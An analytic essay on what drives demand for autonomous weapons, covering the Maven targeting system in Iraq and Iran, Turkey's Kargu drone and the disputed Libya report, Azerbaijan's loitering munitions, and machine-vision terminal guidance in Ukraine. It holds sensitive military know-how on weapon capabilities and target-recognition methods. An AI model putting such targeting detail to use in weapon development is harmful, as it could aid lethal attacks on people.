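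One of the strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about the strike for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Central Command first replied that there was no indication of AI use, then that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one Moore had described. If the command cannot tell which strikes relied on Maven, it can hardly measure whether Maven makes them more accurate.

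### Iran and a permanent program

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a permanent place in the budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Palantir's contract for the system had already grown from $480 million in May 2024 to a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion a year later. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, weapons and commanders across all its forces. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command was already using Maven when Feinberg gave the order. The order came nine days after the bombing began,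 too early to be a judgment of Maven's performance in the war.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to attack each target and proposed how. Staff evidently wanted the system. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, for its article *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, that classified use rose by 89 percent from one month to the next.

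Accounts disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which Palantir had added to Maven. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Claude did not recommend targets directly but helped the other parts of Maven work together. Manson likewise says that language models sped up the process while other software found the targets.

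The strike figures are a poor measure of Maven's effect. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but staff can prepare a list that long before a war begins. They averaged about 340 a day over the 38 days. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, had told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets American forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. If that is right, the campaign used less than a tenth of that capacity, so its pace must have depended more on other things, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting.

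There is some evidence that the number of targets mattered. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites reports that the campaign's commander told Washington in July that the target list was "mostly exhausted". The war was still going on in late November. The Pentagon would not tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed.

On the first day an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing between 156 and 175 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, which fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence records still treated it as part of the base. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Defense One argues that Maven let staff move from proposing to selecting targets faster than they could check the information.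 These explanations are compatible, since the record was wrong before any software used it and a faster process left less time to notice the error. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November.

Maven had become useful in a war very different from the one its first algorithms were trained for. Iran had thousands of fixed military sites, and the White House's count of targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. Finding and ranking these takes a large staff. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the head of the geospatial agency, said that 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was also a war against a state. Demand for decision support therefore does not depend on fighting insurgents, though insurgents may change what the software has to find. In Gaza, for example,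 Israeli software also proposed individual people as targets.

### Schneider and Macdonald's explanation

The beliefs of the people who buy weapons may shape an arsenal more than wars do. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that two beliefs did most to shape the American arsenal of uncrewed weapons. The first, a belief in military revolutions, is that technology advances in leaps and the first country to adopt it wins. The second is that the public will not accept American deaths, so machines should replace soldiers at risk. Crises such as the Vietnam War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave advocates of each belief an opportunity, and each service's traditions affected what it bought.

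Schneider and Macdonald argue that believers in military revolutions gained the upper hand in the 1991 Gulf War, but that after 2001 the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq favoured precise drones that kept Americans out of danger. They argue that this came at the expense of weapons such as cruise missiles and mines, which would be more useful against a strong state.

Concern about casualties explains part of the history of Predator and Reaper. Officials advertised that remote crews faced less danger, but pilots flying high over Afghanistan were also fairly safe, so crew safety cannot be the main reason for preferring drones. Their ability to watch one place all day is a better explanation. Concern for soldiers on the ground, whom drones could warn of bombs and ambushes, was probably more important than concern for crews, though it is hard to separate from the needs of the war. The growth in patrols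 also points to those needs. The Air Force planned twelve patrols for 2010 but was flying 39 before the year began, because commanders kept asking for more.

The belief in military revolutions explains Maven much better. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work believed that military technology advances in successive eras, and he wanted the United States to lead the next one. Analysts had been short of time for years, and RAND researchers had recommended software to help them in 2013, but the Pentagon started Maven only when Work took up the problem.

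Maven was the Pentagon's first attempt to use deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, in a combat theatre. Shanahan said in 2017 that industry was "light years ahead" of the department, so the technology had probably been available for some time before the Pentagon used it, although the software may not have been good enough until then.

In a review of the book, Wes Hutto objects that Schneider and Macdonald present people as driving events, when the events often seem to drive the people, since advocates fail when their technology does not suit the moment. Maven partly supports this criticism, because the needs of a war decided where it started. Its team got the technology adopted in the campaign against Islamic State, while the Pacific command resisted it. But if the shortage of video analysts had been the only reason for the program, it should have shrunk once Islamic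 State lost its territory. Instead, Cukor and his successors extended it to other data, other commands and wars against states. Beliefs about future wars help explain why the program lasted.

Those beliefs had less effect on the decision to fire. Work, the Pentagon's second-highest official, wanted autonomy in weapons as well as in command centres. Yet there is no public evidence that a Predator or Reaper ever selected and attacked a target by itself in the campaigns against insurgents and terrorists.

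## Turkey's Kargu drone, bought for counterterrorism and reported in Libya

Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, seems to break the pattern set by Brimstone and the Reaper. Its maker advertised software that could recognize people, Turkey used it for counterterrorism, and United Nations investigators later described it as an autonomous weapon used in Libya. If these claims are as strong as they look, an army wanted machines to choose human targets in the kind of war where that demand should be weakest.

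### A bomb one soldier could carry

Kargu is a four-rotor loitering munition made by the state-linked company STM. It weighs about seven kilograms, flies for about half an hour and can attack targets up to ten kilometres away with a warhead of about a kilogram. One soldier can launch it in about a minute and watch through its day and thermal cameras. If no target appears, the operator can cancel the attack and fly the drone back, which is impossible with many loitering munitions.

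STM's *Second Export Success of KARGU with Armour-Piercing Warhead* (2025) says that Turkish forces have used the drone since 2018 in counterterrorism, cross-border and other special operations. It does not name the enemy, but Turkey had by then spent decades fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed Kurdish group, at home and in northern Iraq. In January 2020 C4Defence, a Turkish defence magazine, reported the first delivery of an improved version, Kargu-2, of which the armed forces were to receive 356. The magazine said Kargu-2 was more autonomous than its predecessor but did not explain what it could now do by itself.

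With the Kargu, soldiers under fire from a ridge can look behind the ridge and hit the gunman without climbing up or waiting for an aircraft. STM sells the drone as a way to avoid sending people into dangerous areas. But remote control is enough for that, so safety explains the purchase better than it explains any wish to let the drone choose targets.

### What the software recognized and what the operator did

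Kargu's software analyzes the camera picture on board the drone. Its manufacturer, STM, said "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" let the drone respond to fixed or moving targets, and gave "vehicle, person etc." as examples (quoted in an article from The Verge, reproduced in Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the International Committee of the Red Cross website). According to Shephard Media's *STM's Kargu passes precision strike test*, the drone could recognize and strike targets "in complex and crowded areas".

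Software can recognize a person much more easily than it can tell whether that person is a fighter. The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu points out in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) that software looking for weapons might pick out a farmer who carries a rifle to defend his land. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, told The Verge that the risk of misidentification made Kargu more worrying than Harpy, the Israeli munition that homes in on radars. A child does not carry a powerful radar, but an image classifier might mistake the child for a soldier.

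STM says the software never has to make that judgement alone. The drone flies itself to the area and attacks only after the operator has found and confirmed the target on the screen. An announcement by STM (2021) described missions as under the operator's complete control, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only", but also credited the drone's effectiveness partly to its "target recognition system". The two statements are compatible if the software marks possible targets on the screen and leaves the choice to the operator.

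Used that way, Kargu is semi-autonomous by the American definition. It would become an autonomous weapon if its software could find a person and begin the dive without waiting for the operator. A drone that already classifies people and steers itself has most of the necessary parts, so the only difference may be a software setting. Kallenborn called autonomy "at core, a matter of programming" and pointed out that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself would look exactly like one under manual control.

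### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored violations of the arms embargo for the Security Council, made Kargu famous with a passage in its report on the fighting of 2020.

At the end of 2019 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a Libyan commander, controlled the roads into Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognized government. They had fighter aircraft, attack helicopters and armed drones, and their Pantsir air-defence systems easily shot down the government's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones. Turkey then sent frigates, anti-aircraft missiles, artillery, military advisers and jamming equipment to the government. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive.

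The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", a category that appeared to include both Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", giving them "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

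Because of the word "or", the first sentence would be true even if pilots flying the armed drones had carried out nearly all the attacks. The second sentence is stronger evidence. "Were programmed" describes weapons in Libya, and "find" implies that they could look for a target after launch, which would satisfy the American definition. But the panel described how the weapons were programmed, and left open whether any of them attacked after losing contact with an operator.

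It also gave no place, date or death toll for a Kargu attack, and did not identify who was operating the drones. The annex it cited for Kargu is an infographic about the weapon. Its general account of the campaign drew on confidential military sources, UN mission reports, published policy papers and social media commentary, but it did not indicate which of these supported the sentence about programming.

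Many news reports, including Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), dated the attack to March 2020, but that seems to be the date of the offensive. The panel's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May. The drone could have arrived well before it was identified, but the later date also fits the course of the fighting, since Haftar's forces did not leave the outskirts of Tripoli until early June.

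The Verge also quoted the panel as finding that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the report those words refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems. The panel attributed the Pantsir losses to both piloted drones and autonomous weapons, and the autonomous weapons may have included munitions other than Kargu. The table lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April, among the weapons sent to the government's side. Harpy can certainly search without an operator, so it fits "fire, forget and find" better than a small drone with an anti-personnel warhead.

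### Why the case is still disputed

KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, noted that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths from autonomous weapons. It also quoted Kallenborn's much-repeated remark that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of AI-based autonomous weapons killing someone. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, a specialist in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was." He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

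STM denied the allegation, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company knows what its software can do, but it had a strong reason to play down the drone's autonomy. The 2021 announcement that Kargu was autonomous only in navigation was a press release about the drone's first export contract. Turkey could have helped settle the matter, but the panel complained that Turkey had either not answered its questions about arms transfers or given little detail.

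Part of the disagreement is about definitions. McDonald explained that some people call every loitering munition a lethal autonomous weapon while others distinguish the two, and the panel grouped them together in one sentence. Even with a better definition, answering the factual question would take the drones' software settings, flight logs or an operator's testimony, none of which is public.

Nasu considers the search for a first victim misguided. He is more concerned with whether the drone could operate lawfully, particularly against retreating troops, because some may be wounded or trying to surrender and the law forbids attacking those soldiers. The software might treat a dropped rifle as a sign of surrender, but an unconscious man may still have a rifle beside him. Nasu argues that commanders can largely avoid having to tell fighters from civilians by using such drones only where no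 civilians are present, but this would not protect a wounded soldier.

Even if Kallenborn's reading is right, the attacks did not take place in a counterinsurgency. Both sides had air defences and armed drones, and Haftar's side also had jets. Turkey was jamming Haftar's drones, and the panel found that his side had acquired an anti-drone gun, a device that usually works by jamming. Lawyers classify the war as a civil war, but its fighting had the features that create demand for autonomy in peer conflict. Although Turkey bought Kargu for counterterrorism, the disputed evidence of its autonomous use comes from a much more conventional war. No comparable report of autonomous use has come from Turkey's counterterrorism operations.

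### From insurgents to armoured vehicles

The allegation did not stop STM from exporting Kargu. It signed its first export contract in 2021, with an unnamed customer, and by 2024 it had exported the drone to more than ten countries on three continents. STM (2026) reported that 15 countries use it. The company had given the same figure in January 2026 for its whole family of small drones, so the count for Kargu alone may be a little lower.

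The first versions of Kargu carried anti-personnel warheads. STM finished fitting an armour-piercing warhead in 2024 and had signed two export contracts for it by June 2025, both with countries that already used the anti-personnel version. Soldiers can swap the warheads in the field. STM is also developing a seeker designed to home in on radio signals from air-defence radars, jammers and the controllers of enemy drones, according to Army Recognition's *Türkiye's STM Delivers KARGU And ALPAGU Loitering Munitions To European NATO Country* (2026). Kargu can now also dive on a target without satellite navigation, and Janes, a defence publisher, reports STM's claim that the drone can operate despite electronic warfare.

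Radars and jammers are mostly army equipment, although irregular groups also fly drones. Army Recognition reports that an unnamed buyer, a member of both NATO and the European Union, will mount Kargu on armoured vehicles and connect it to its command network. The purchase looks like preparation for war against another army, and the site links it to the war in Ukraine.

This is good evidence that the market has widened, but weaker evidence that buyers have moved away from fighting insurgents. STM was already working on armour-piercing ammunition when Shephard Media reported the early strike test. STM presented the finished warhead as a contribution to the fight against terrorism, and insurgents also use vehicles and fortified positions. As of June 2025, only two foreign buyers had ordered the armour-piercing version, while more than ten were using the anti-personnel one. No buyer has publicly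 ordered the radio seeker. STM rarely names its customers, so outsiders cannot check which enemies those customers have in mind. Its new features show what it expects to sell, which may differ from what buyers want.

STM has become more open about autonomy in its work on swarms. In July 2025 it showed six Kargus with a mixture of warheads attacking together (STM, 2025). In a live-fire test the following January, STM says, the drones divided themselves among three targets and attacked after a single command from one operator. A person still approved the attack, but one approval now covered several strikes.

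In October 2026 twenty Kargus attacked simulated enemy infantry in a Turkish army exercise, again with one operator. According to Bulut Kartal's report for the state news agency Anadolu, *STM'nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu* (2026), which is based on a company statement, the drones detected and classified targets and shared them with each other before splitting into two groups of ten. STM also said that its swarm drones can tell people from vehicles and engage "autonomously" according to the type of target and the warhead they carry.

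That goes well beyond autonomy for navigation only. The exercise does not show that the Kargu-2 of 2020 could do the same, since STM had six years to improve the software. STM says a swarm is meant to overwhelm enemy defences with many drones at once, which is a reason to want one in a war against a well-equipped army. But the targets in the exercise were people on foot, and an army that can send twenty drones against a platoon could also send them against a band of insurgents.

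### What Turkey paid for

The order for 356 drones shows that Turkey wanted Kargu-2, but it is much less certain that Turkey wanted a weapon able to act alone. Nearly everything that makes the drone attractive to a counterterrorism unit would remain if an operator had to approve every strike. The unit would still have a small guided bomb with a camera, light enough to carry and accurate enough to use against one gunman. Some automation would also help, since software that flies the drone frees the soldier to look for targets, and software that keeps a target in view is useful if the drone loses its signal behind a hill during the dive.

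Buyers may also have paid for a capability that they did not plan to use immediately. Turkey could have valued the option of attacking without a data link in some later war while keeping its operators in control against insurgents. The Turkish forces' requirement for STM or their instructions to operators might show whether it did, but neither is public. STM's advertising is weak evidence because its emphasis has changed. The company promoted recognition of people, then stressed human control while seeking export customers after the Libya report, and now promotes autonomous swarms.

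Kargu disproves the broadest version of the peer-conflict explanation, that only war between well-armed forces creates demand for military autonomy. Turkish forces fighting irregular groups took up a drone that navigates by itself and helps its operator recognize and hit targets. There is little evidence that they wanted it to select people without an operator, and the best-known allegation of such use comes from Libya. But the Libyan case shows that little may separate the two kinds of demand in practice. The UN panel identified Kargu-2 there less than four months after the first delivery to Turkish forces. An army that buys a weapon for counterterrorism can soon be using it, or supplying it to an ally, in a war where radio links are less reliable and there is more reason to let the software choose targets.

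## Azerbaijan's loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh

Turkey bought Kargu for counterterrorism, but it soon appeared in a very different war. Azerbaijan, by contrast, bought its armed drones to fight a neighbouring state. Armenian forces had held most of Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan's borders, since winning a war over it in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and retook much of the territory in 44 days. Both armies had tanks, air defences and jammers, so if peer conflict creates demand for weapons that choose their own targets, that demand should be visible in what Azerbaijan bought and how it fought.

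### Israeli munitions, then Turkish drones

Azerbaijan had oil and gas money to spend, and it imported 8.2 times as many major arms as Armenia in 2011–20, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Russia supplied 60 percent of Azerbaijan's imports over the decade. Israel supplied 27 percent, but its share was 69 percent in 2016–20, when Azerbaijan received most of its loitering munitions.

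Azerbaijan's largest loitering munition was the Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, which SIPRI thinks first reached Azerbaijan in about 2015. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) list two smaller types that followed between 2016 and 2019, the Orbiter 1K from Aeronautics and the SkyStriker from Elbit Systems. Bode and Watts estimate that Azerbaijan had 50 Harops, 80 Orbiters and 100 SkyStrikers. The numbers are rough because Israel left its sales to Azerbaijan out of its reports to the UN arms register.

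One of these sales, of the Orbiter 1K, caused a scandal after a test in Azerbaijan in August 2017 ended with a munition flying at an Armenian position. An Israeli investigation found that the manufacturer had breached regulations, and Israel halted sales until January 2019, according to Drone Wars UK's *The use of drones in the ongoing Nagorno-Karabakh conflict*.

Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven drone that a crew flies by remote control, came last. It carries up to four small guided bombs and can release them from about eight kilometres away. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* cites reports that Azerbaijan bought it as late as June 2020, and SIPRI counts at least five delivered before the war. Drone Wars UK doubted that Azerbaijani crews could have learned to use it so quickly and thought Turkish crews were more likely to be flying it. John Antal writes in the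 trade magazine European Security & Defence that Turkey had trained Azerbaijani operators beforehand.

Azerbaijan had a defence budget of under $2 billion and a weak air force, which gave it a reason to buy all of these weapons that had little to do with autonomy. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* describes Azerbaijan's drones and missiles as a fairly cheap substitute that let it hit reserves and supplies far behind the front. Antal puts the price of a Harop at about $70,000 and a TB2 at about $3.5 million.

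### From Harpy to Harop

Harop grew out of Harpy, the radar-hunting munition that IAI began developing in the 1980s to counter improving air defences. According to Watts and Bode's catalogue, the crew sets a search area and the radio frequencies to listen for before launch. The munition launches from a canister on a truck, flies to the area and circles. If it picks up a matching signal, it dives at the source. If the radar shuts down during the dive, Harpy breaks off and resumes circling. A newer version that finds nothing can attack a secondary target or ditch in a place chosen beforehand. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) calls Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

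Harpy can find only radars that are switched on. In the late 1990s IAI started work on the Harop, which carries day and night cameras and a two-way data link. It still flies itself to a holding area, where an operator uses the cameras to pick a target. The munition then tracks the target and dives on it, and the operator can call off the attack during the dive. By the American test, a Harop used this way is semi-autonomous.

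With the camera, Harop could attack targets that emit no radar signals. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists tanks, command posts and supply depots among them. Harop could also be used in more kinds of war. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* presented it as a weapon for the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), but Airforce Technology, a trade website, also lists urban warfare and counterterrorism among its uses. IAI advertises the operator's ability to abort an attack as a way to avoid harming bystanders. The Orbiter 1K is even further from Harpy's original purpose. Its manufacturer offers it to infantry and special forces for attacks on people and unarmoured vehicles.

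IAI later combined both methods in the Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019. It can attack an active radar by itself, but an operator must approve a target it sees only through its camera. How much the designers left to the machine depends more on the type of target than on the type of war.

China, India, South Korea and Turkey had all bought Harpy, but it does not appear in the lists of Azerbaijan's drones that Bode and Watts and other researchers have compiled. Azerbaijan faced an army with many radars and still preferred the model with an operator, probably because that model could attack almost everything else the army owned.

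### Forty-four days of losses

Azerbaijan first targeted Armenian air defences, using old An-2 biplanes converted to remote control as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars or fired, they revealed their positions, and Azerbaijan attacked them with Harop loitering munitions and other weapons. It then used its drones against targets behind the front. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, found that the drones hit nearly twice as many artillery pieces and rocket launchers as tanks and other armoured vehicles, as well as many trucks.

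The best record of the damage comes from Oryx (2020), a website whose volunteers count only losses visible in photographs or video. It lists 844 Armenian vehicles and heavy weapons destroyed, including 146 tanks, and 139 Azerbaijani ones. Mitzer and Oliemans, who run the site, attribute 567 of these Armenian losses to TB2s, which are remotely piloted, and 74 to loitering munitions, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

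Loitering munitions had a larger part in the attack on air defences. According to the entries in Oryx's list, they destroyed 11 pieces of missile-system equipment and 7 radars, compared with 19 and 6 for the TB2. They also destroyed every S-300 launcher for which the list identifies the weapon used. The S-300 was Armenia's longest-range air-defence weapon.

These figures probably underrepresent artillery, and they omit misses, because Azerbaijan filmed its drone strikes and published the successes. Hecht points out that TB2s recorded most of the published videos, including those of strikes by loitering munitions, so it is not always clear whether a TB2 destroyed a target or only filmed the strike.

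### Whether any weapon chose its own target

The TB2's crew chose its targets, so the question of autonomy concerns the loitering munitions. The main evidence that they attacked autonomously comes from the use of An-2 decoys. The analyst Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote, writes that the Harop "picked up the radar signal" of the batteries that engaged the biplanes and crashed into them. Harpy attacks this way, without an operator choosing the target. Airforce Technology also says that Harop has both a radar-homing system and cameras, but Watts and Bode's catalogue and IAI's current brochure list only cameras. Postma may have described the older Harpy, or IAI may have sold more than one version of Harop.

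The pattern of hits suggests that people usually chose the targets. Only seven of the 74 targets were separate radars, though some missile vehicles, such as the Osa, also carry radars. According to Oryx's entries, the others included 13 tanks, 11 rocket launchers and about 20 trucks and other light vehicles, none of which could be found by a seeker that homes in on radar emissions. Two more munitions struck dummy Osas, presumably because someone saw them and mistook them for real ones.

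Hecht describes how Azerbaijani forces used a drone at a safe distance to follow a Tor, the most modern air-defence vehicle the Armenians had. They waited until its crew folded the antenna and drove it into a garage, then struck it with several loitering munitions. The attack relied on people to watch the vehicle and decide when to strike, because a munition that homes on radar could not have found it with its radar off.

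Software could in principle have picked out tanks or trucks from the camera picture. Elbit calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says that it strikes targets an operator has designated. One of its officials told Defense News that choosing a target was "really just dragging an icon on the screen", and the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. Early press coverage described the Orbiter 1K as finding and destroying targets on its own. Bode and Watts conclude that all three munitions may be able to attack without human assessment, but that their makers describe them as needing a person's approval. How carefully operators used that approval is unknown.

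The same doubt applies to an earlier strike in April 2016, when a Harop hit a bus of Armenian volunteers during four days of fighting and killed seven, according to an Armenian defence ministry spokesman. *Time* later raised the possibility that they were the first people killed by a "killer robot". No public evidence about the strike supports that, and Harop needed its camera and operator to attack targets such as buses.

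The evidence is biased, however, because a munition that sends back video of its own dive has a working data link, so an operator could have been watching. A munition that lost its link and attacked anyway would leave no video from its own camera and might be missing from the count. The record can therefore show that human selection was common, but it cannot rule out a few strikes without it.

### Weak air defences and working radio links

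Several analysts think Azerbaijan's drones succeeded because Armenia could do little to stop them. Kofman (2020) called their use "an evolution more so than a revolution" and compared it with what air power had long done to ground forces with poor air defences. CSIS describes most of Armenia's air defence systems as obsolete Soviet designs that could not reach the TB2's altitude. Hecht adds that the longer-range systems were set to ignore anything as small and slow as a drone. Armenia had only about six Tor air defence systems, and it deployed them singly instead of where they could protect each other. Even *Five key military takeaways from Azerbaijani-Armenian war*, an analysis in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, says drones alone would not be enough against a robust enemy with networked defences.

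These studies are mostly about air power, but their findings matter for autonomy. Azerbaijan's TB2 crews, like the American Reaper crews, could usually stay out of the enemy's reach and in contact with their aircraft, so they had little need for software to choose targets.

Mitzer and Oliemans object that the equipment's age was not the whole problem, since the modern Tor and Russian-made jammers such as the Repellent-1 also failed. Oryx's list does include two destroyed Tors and two destroyed Repellents. This is a fair answer to those who blame the failure on old Soviet equipment, though a handful of modern vehicles without cover is a weak defence. But it does not help the case for autonomy, because if newer jammers also failed, the operators' links were even safer than the sceptics supposed.

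CSIS reports that Russian-supplied Polye-21 jamming systems disrupted Azerbaijan's drones, but only for four days. Hecht mentions an Armenian claim that there were no drone strikes on at least four days. If these were the same days, Azerbaijan grounded its drones, or lost the use of them, while the jamming worked. An army that trusted its munitions to find targets on their own would have had good reason to launch them then. The dates are too vague to show whether the days match, and bad weather could also explain a day without strikes.

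According to RUSI's analysts, Armenia could not simply have jammed harder, because a powerful jammer gives away its own position. Attacking the command link is the easiest way to bring down a TB2, but jammers must be plentiful, mobile and well protected to last. Ukraine and Russia later fielded such jamming along much of their front, and both turned to drones with fibre-optic cables or onboard guidance.

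### Whether drones decided the war

Antal called this the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons". Oryx's *A Monument of Victory* (2021) argued that without the TB2, Nagorno-Karabakh would probably still be under Armenian control. Arayik Harutyunyan, the leader of the Karabakh Armenians, also blamed drones for the defeat. He said that his side had defended itself against them for only several days, according to the Topchubashov Center (2020), a research group in Baku.

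Hecht replies that the ground fighting was too bloody for drones to have won the war. Azerbaijan admitted at least 2,900 dead, against almost 4,000 Armenian dead and missing, and its first ground attacks failed. Kills that can be attributed to drones with certainty averaged 13 a day. He also thinks a capable conventional air force would have done at least as well as the drones.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hecht agrees that Azerbaijan could not have achieved the same success without drones, and Antal grants that good weather and ineffective defences helped. Some of the disagreement comes from different figures for tank losses. Antal credits drones with destroying as many as 185 tanks, while Oryx documented 146 destroyed by all weapons together. Oryx's figure is a minimum, but ECFR's *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh* also considers the claimed losses exaggerated,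 and it gives Turkish military advisers as much credit as the equipment.

Hecht's comparison with a conventional air force leaves out that Azerbaijan bought drones because it did not have one. He recognizes this when he calls the change strategic, since cheap drones give small states and armed groups a kind of air power they could never afford before. That is strong evidence of demand for uncrewed weapons in war between states. It is much weaker evidence of demand for weapons that work without their operators, because an inexpensive remote-controlled aircraft gave Azerbaijan most of what it wanted.

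### What other armies took from it

Azerbaijan's strike videos served as advertising. Antal wrote that the TB2 and Harop had become the "hottest items" on the arms market, and at least 34 countries besides Turkey have bought the TB2, according to *Baykar Bayraktar TB2* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Azerbaijan again used the TB2 extensively against Armenian positions in the border fighting of September 2022, according to *War Once More* (Janovsky, Dan and colleagues, 2022).

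The effect on orders for loitering munitions is harder to trace. Within about a year of the war, Morocco had reportedly agreed to pay $22 million for Harops and an unnamed Asian state had ordered a naval version. The timing is consistent with the war having influenced these orders, but neither buyer is known to have given it as a reason. India has the best-documented connection. Its army ordered more than 100 SkyStrikers in September 2021, and an Indian press report on the order pointed to the munition's use against moving vehicles in Karabakh, but the headline linked the purchase to India's disputed frontiers with China and Pakistan. India had also bought both Harpy and Harop before the war, so Karabakh may have influenced its choice of model more than its decision to buy.

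Analysts most often drew lessons about defence. ECFR warned European governments that most of their armies had given up mobile anti-aircraft guns that could shoot down drones since the Cold War. RUSI argued that Western forces should expect attacks deep in their rear, even from weaker enemies, and find interceptors cheaper than missiles costing millions of dollars. Jamestown Foundation's *A Dangerous Drone for All Seasons* reports that Russian analysts also saw the war as proof that armed drones were a threat. But the NESA Center, a Pentagon-funded institute, observed in *Lessons Learned 2020 Nagorno Karabakh Armenia Azerbaijan War* (2022) that smaller and regional powers seemed to pay more attention to the war than global ones. CSIS noted that the United States, China and Russia were already developing defences against drones, so their later purchases cannot simply be attributed to Karabakh.

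Demand for a weapon that needs no operator is clearer in Taiwan, and it predates the war. Taiwan first displayed the Chien Hsiang in 2017 and started producing it in late 2019, with 104 planned. Watts and Bode describe it as a near-copy of Harpy. The Chien Hsiang is designed to search for enemy radars and may be able to attack them without supervision. Promotional material shows it attacking what looks like a Chinese aircraft carrier group. Taiwan wanted it for a war against a much stronger enemy than Armenia, one that could be expected to cut the operators' links to the weapon.

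## Ukraine and Russia: drones that must work when the radio link is cut

Taiwan wanted the Chien Hsiang for a war in which China might cut its operators' links. Ukraine and Russia have been fighting that kind of war since 2022, with jammers on both sides of the front. So far, both armies have mostly wanted drones that can reach a target the pilot has already chosen, although demand for weapons that choose their own targets should be easiest to find in this war.

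### From radio to glass fibre

The war's most common short-range strike weapon is the cheap first-person-view (FPV) drone. Bondar and Mande estimate in their CSIS paper that drones of all kinds now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

The first FPVs depended on an ordinary radio link, which the enemy could jam and which could drop out when the drone went behind a hill or a row of houses. These dropouts tend to come just before impact, because the drone has to descend to hit a target on the ground. If the pilot's picture cut out at that point, the drone was usually lost.

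Each side tried to jam the other's drones and protect its own from jamming. Drones with fibre-optic cables appeared in 2024, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026). These drones unwind a thin glass fibre as they fly. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact.

Jamming still matters in Ukraine because many drones still fly by radio. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimates that Ukraine's output of electronic-warfare equipment tripled in 2025, to $220 million, which suggests that the equipment still works. Kostiuk and colleagues therefore go too far in judging that control by cable made the contest in jamming obsolete.

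Fibre-optic cable solves the problem of jamming without any autonomy. KSE calls the rapid spread of fibre-optic FPVs a defining trend of the 2025 market and attributes it to heavier jamming. So an enemy with good jammers creates demand both for links that cannot be jammed and for weapons that need no link.

Fibre adds weight and can snag or snap, and the manufacturer has to buy kilometres of it for a drone that will probably fly once. World fibre prices rose so fast that the Ukrainian government introduced a way to adjust the value of contracts for these drones. Higher prices make software more attractive, because copying it costs almost nothing, although every drone still needs a small computer to run it.

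Work on the software began before the cable spread. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both countries have increasingly focused on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. Ukraine did so because Russian jamming was cutting pilots off from their drones before the drones reached their targets. This is unusually direct evidence that a well-equipped enemy created demand for terminal guidance.

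### How the drone finishes the attack

The pilot still flies most of the mission and marks the target on the screen. The software then stores an image of the target, finds it in each new camera frame and corrects the drone's course as the target moves.

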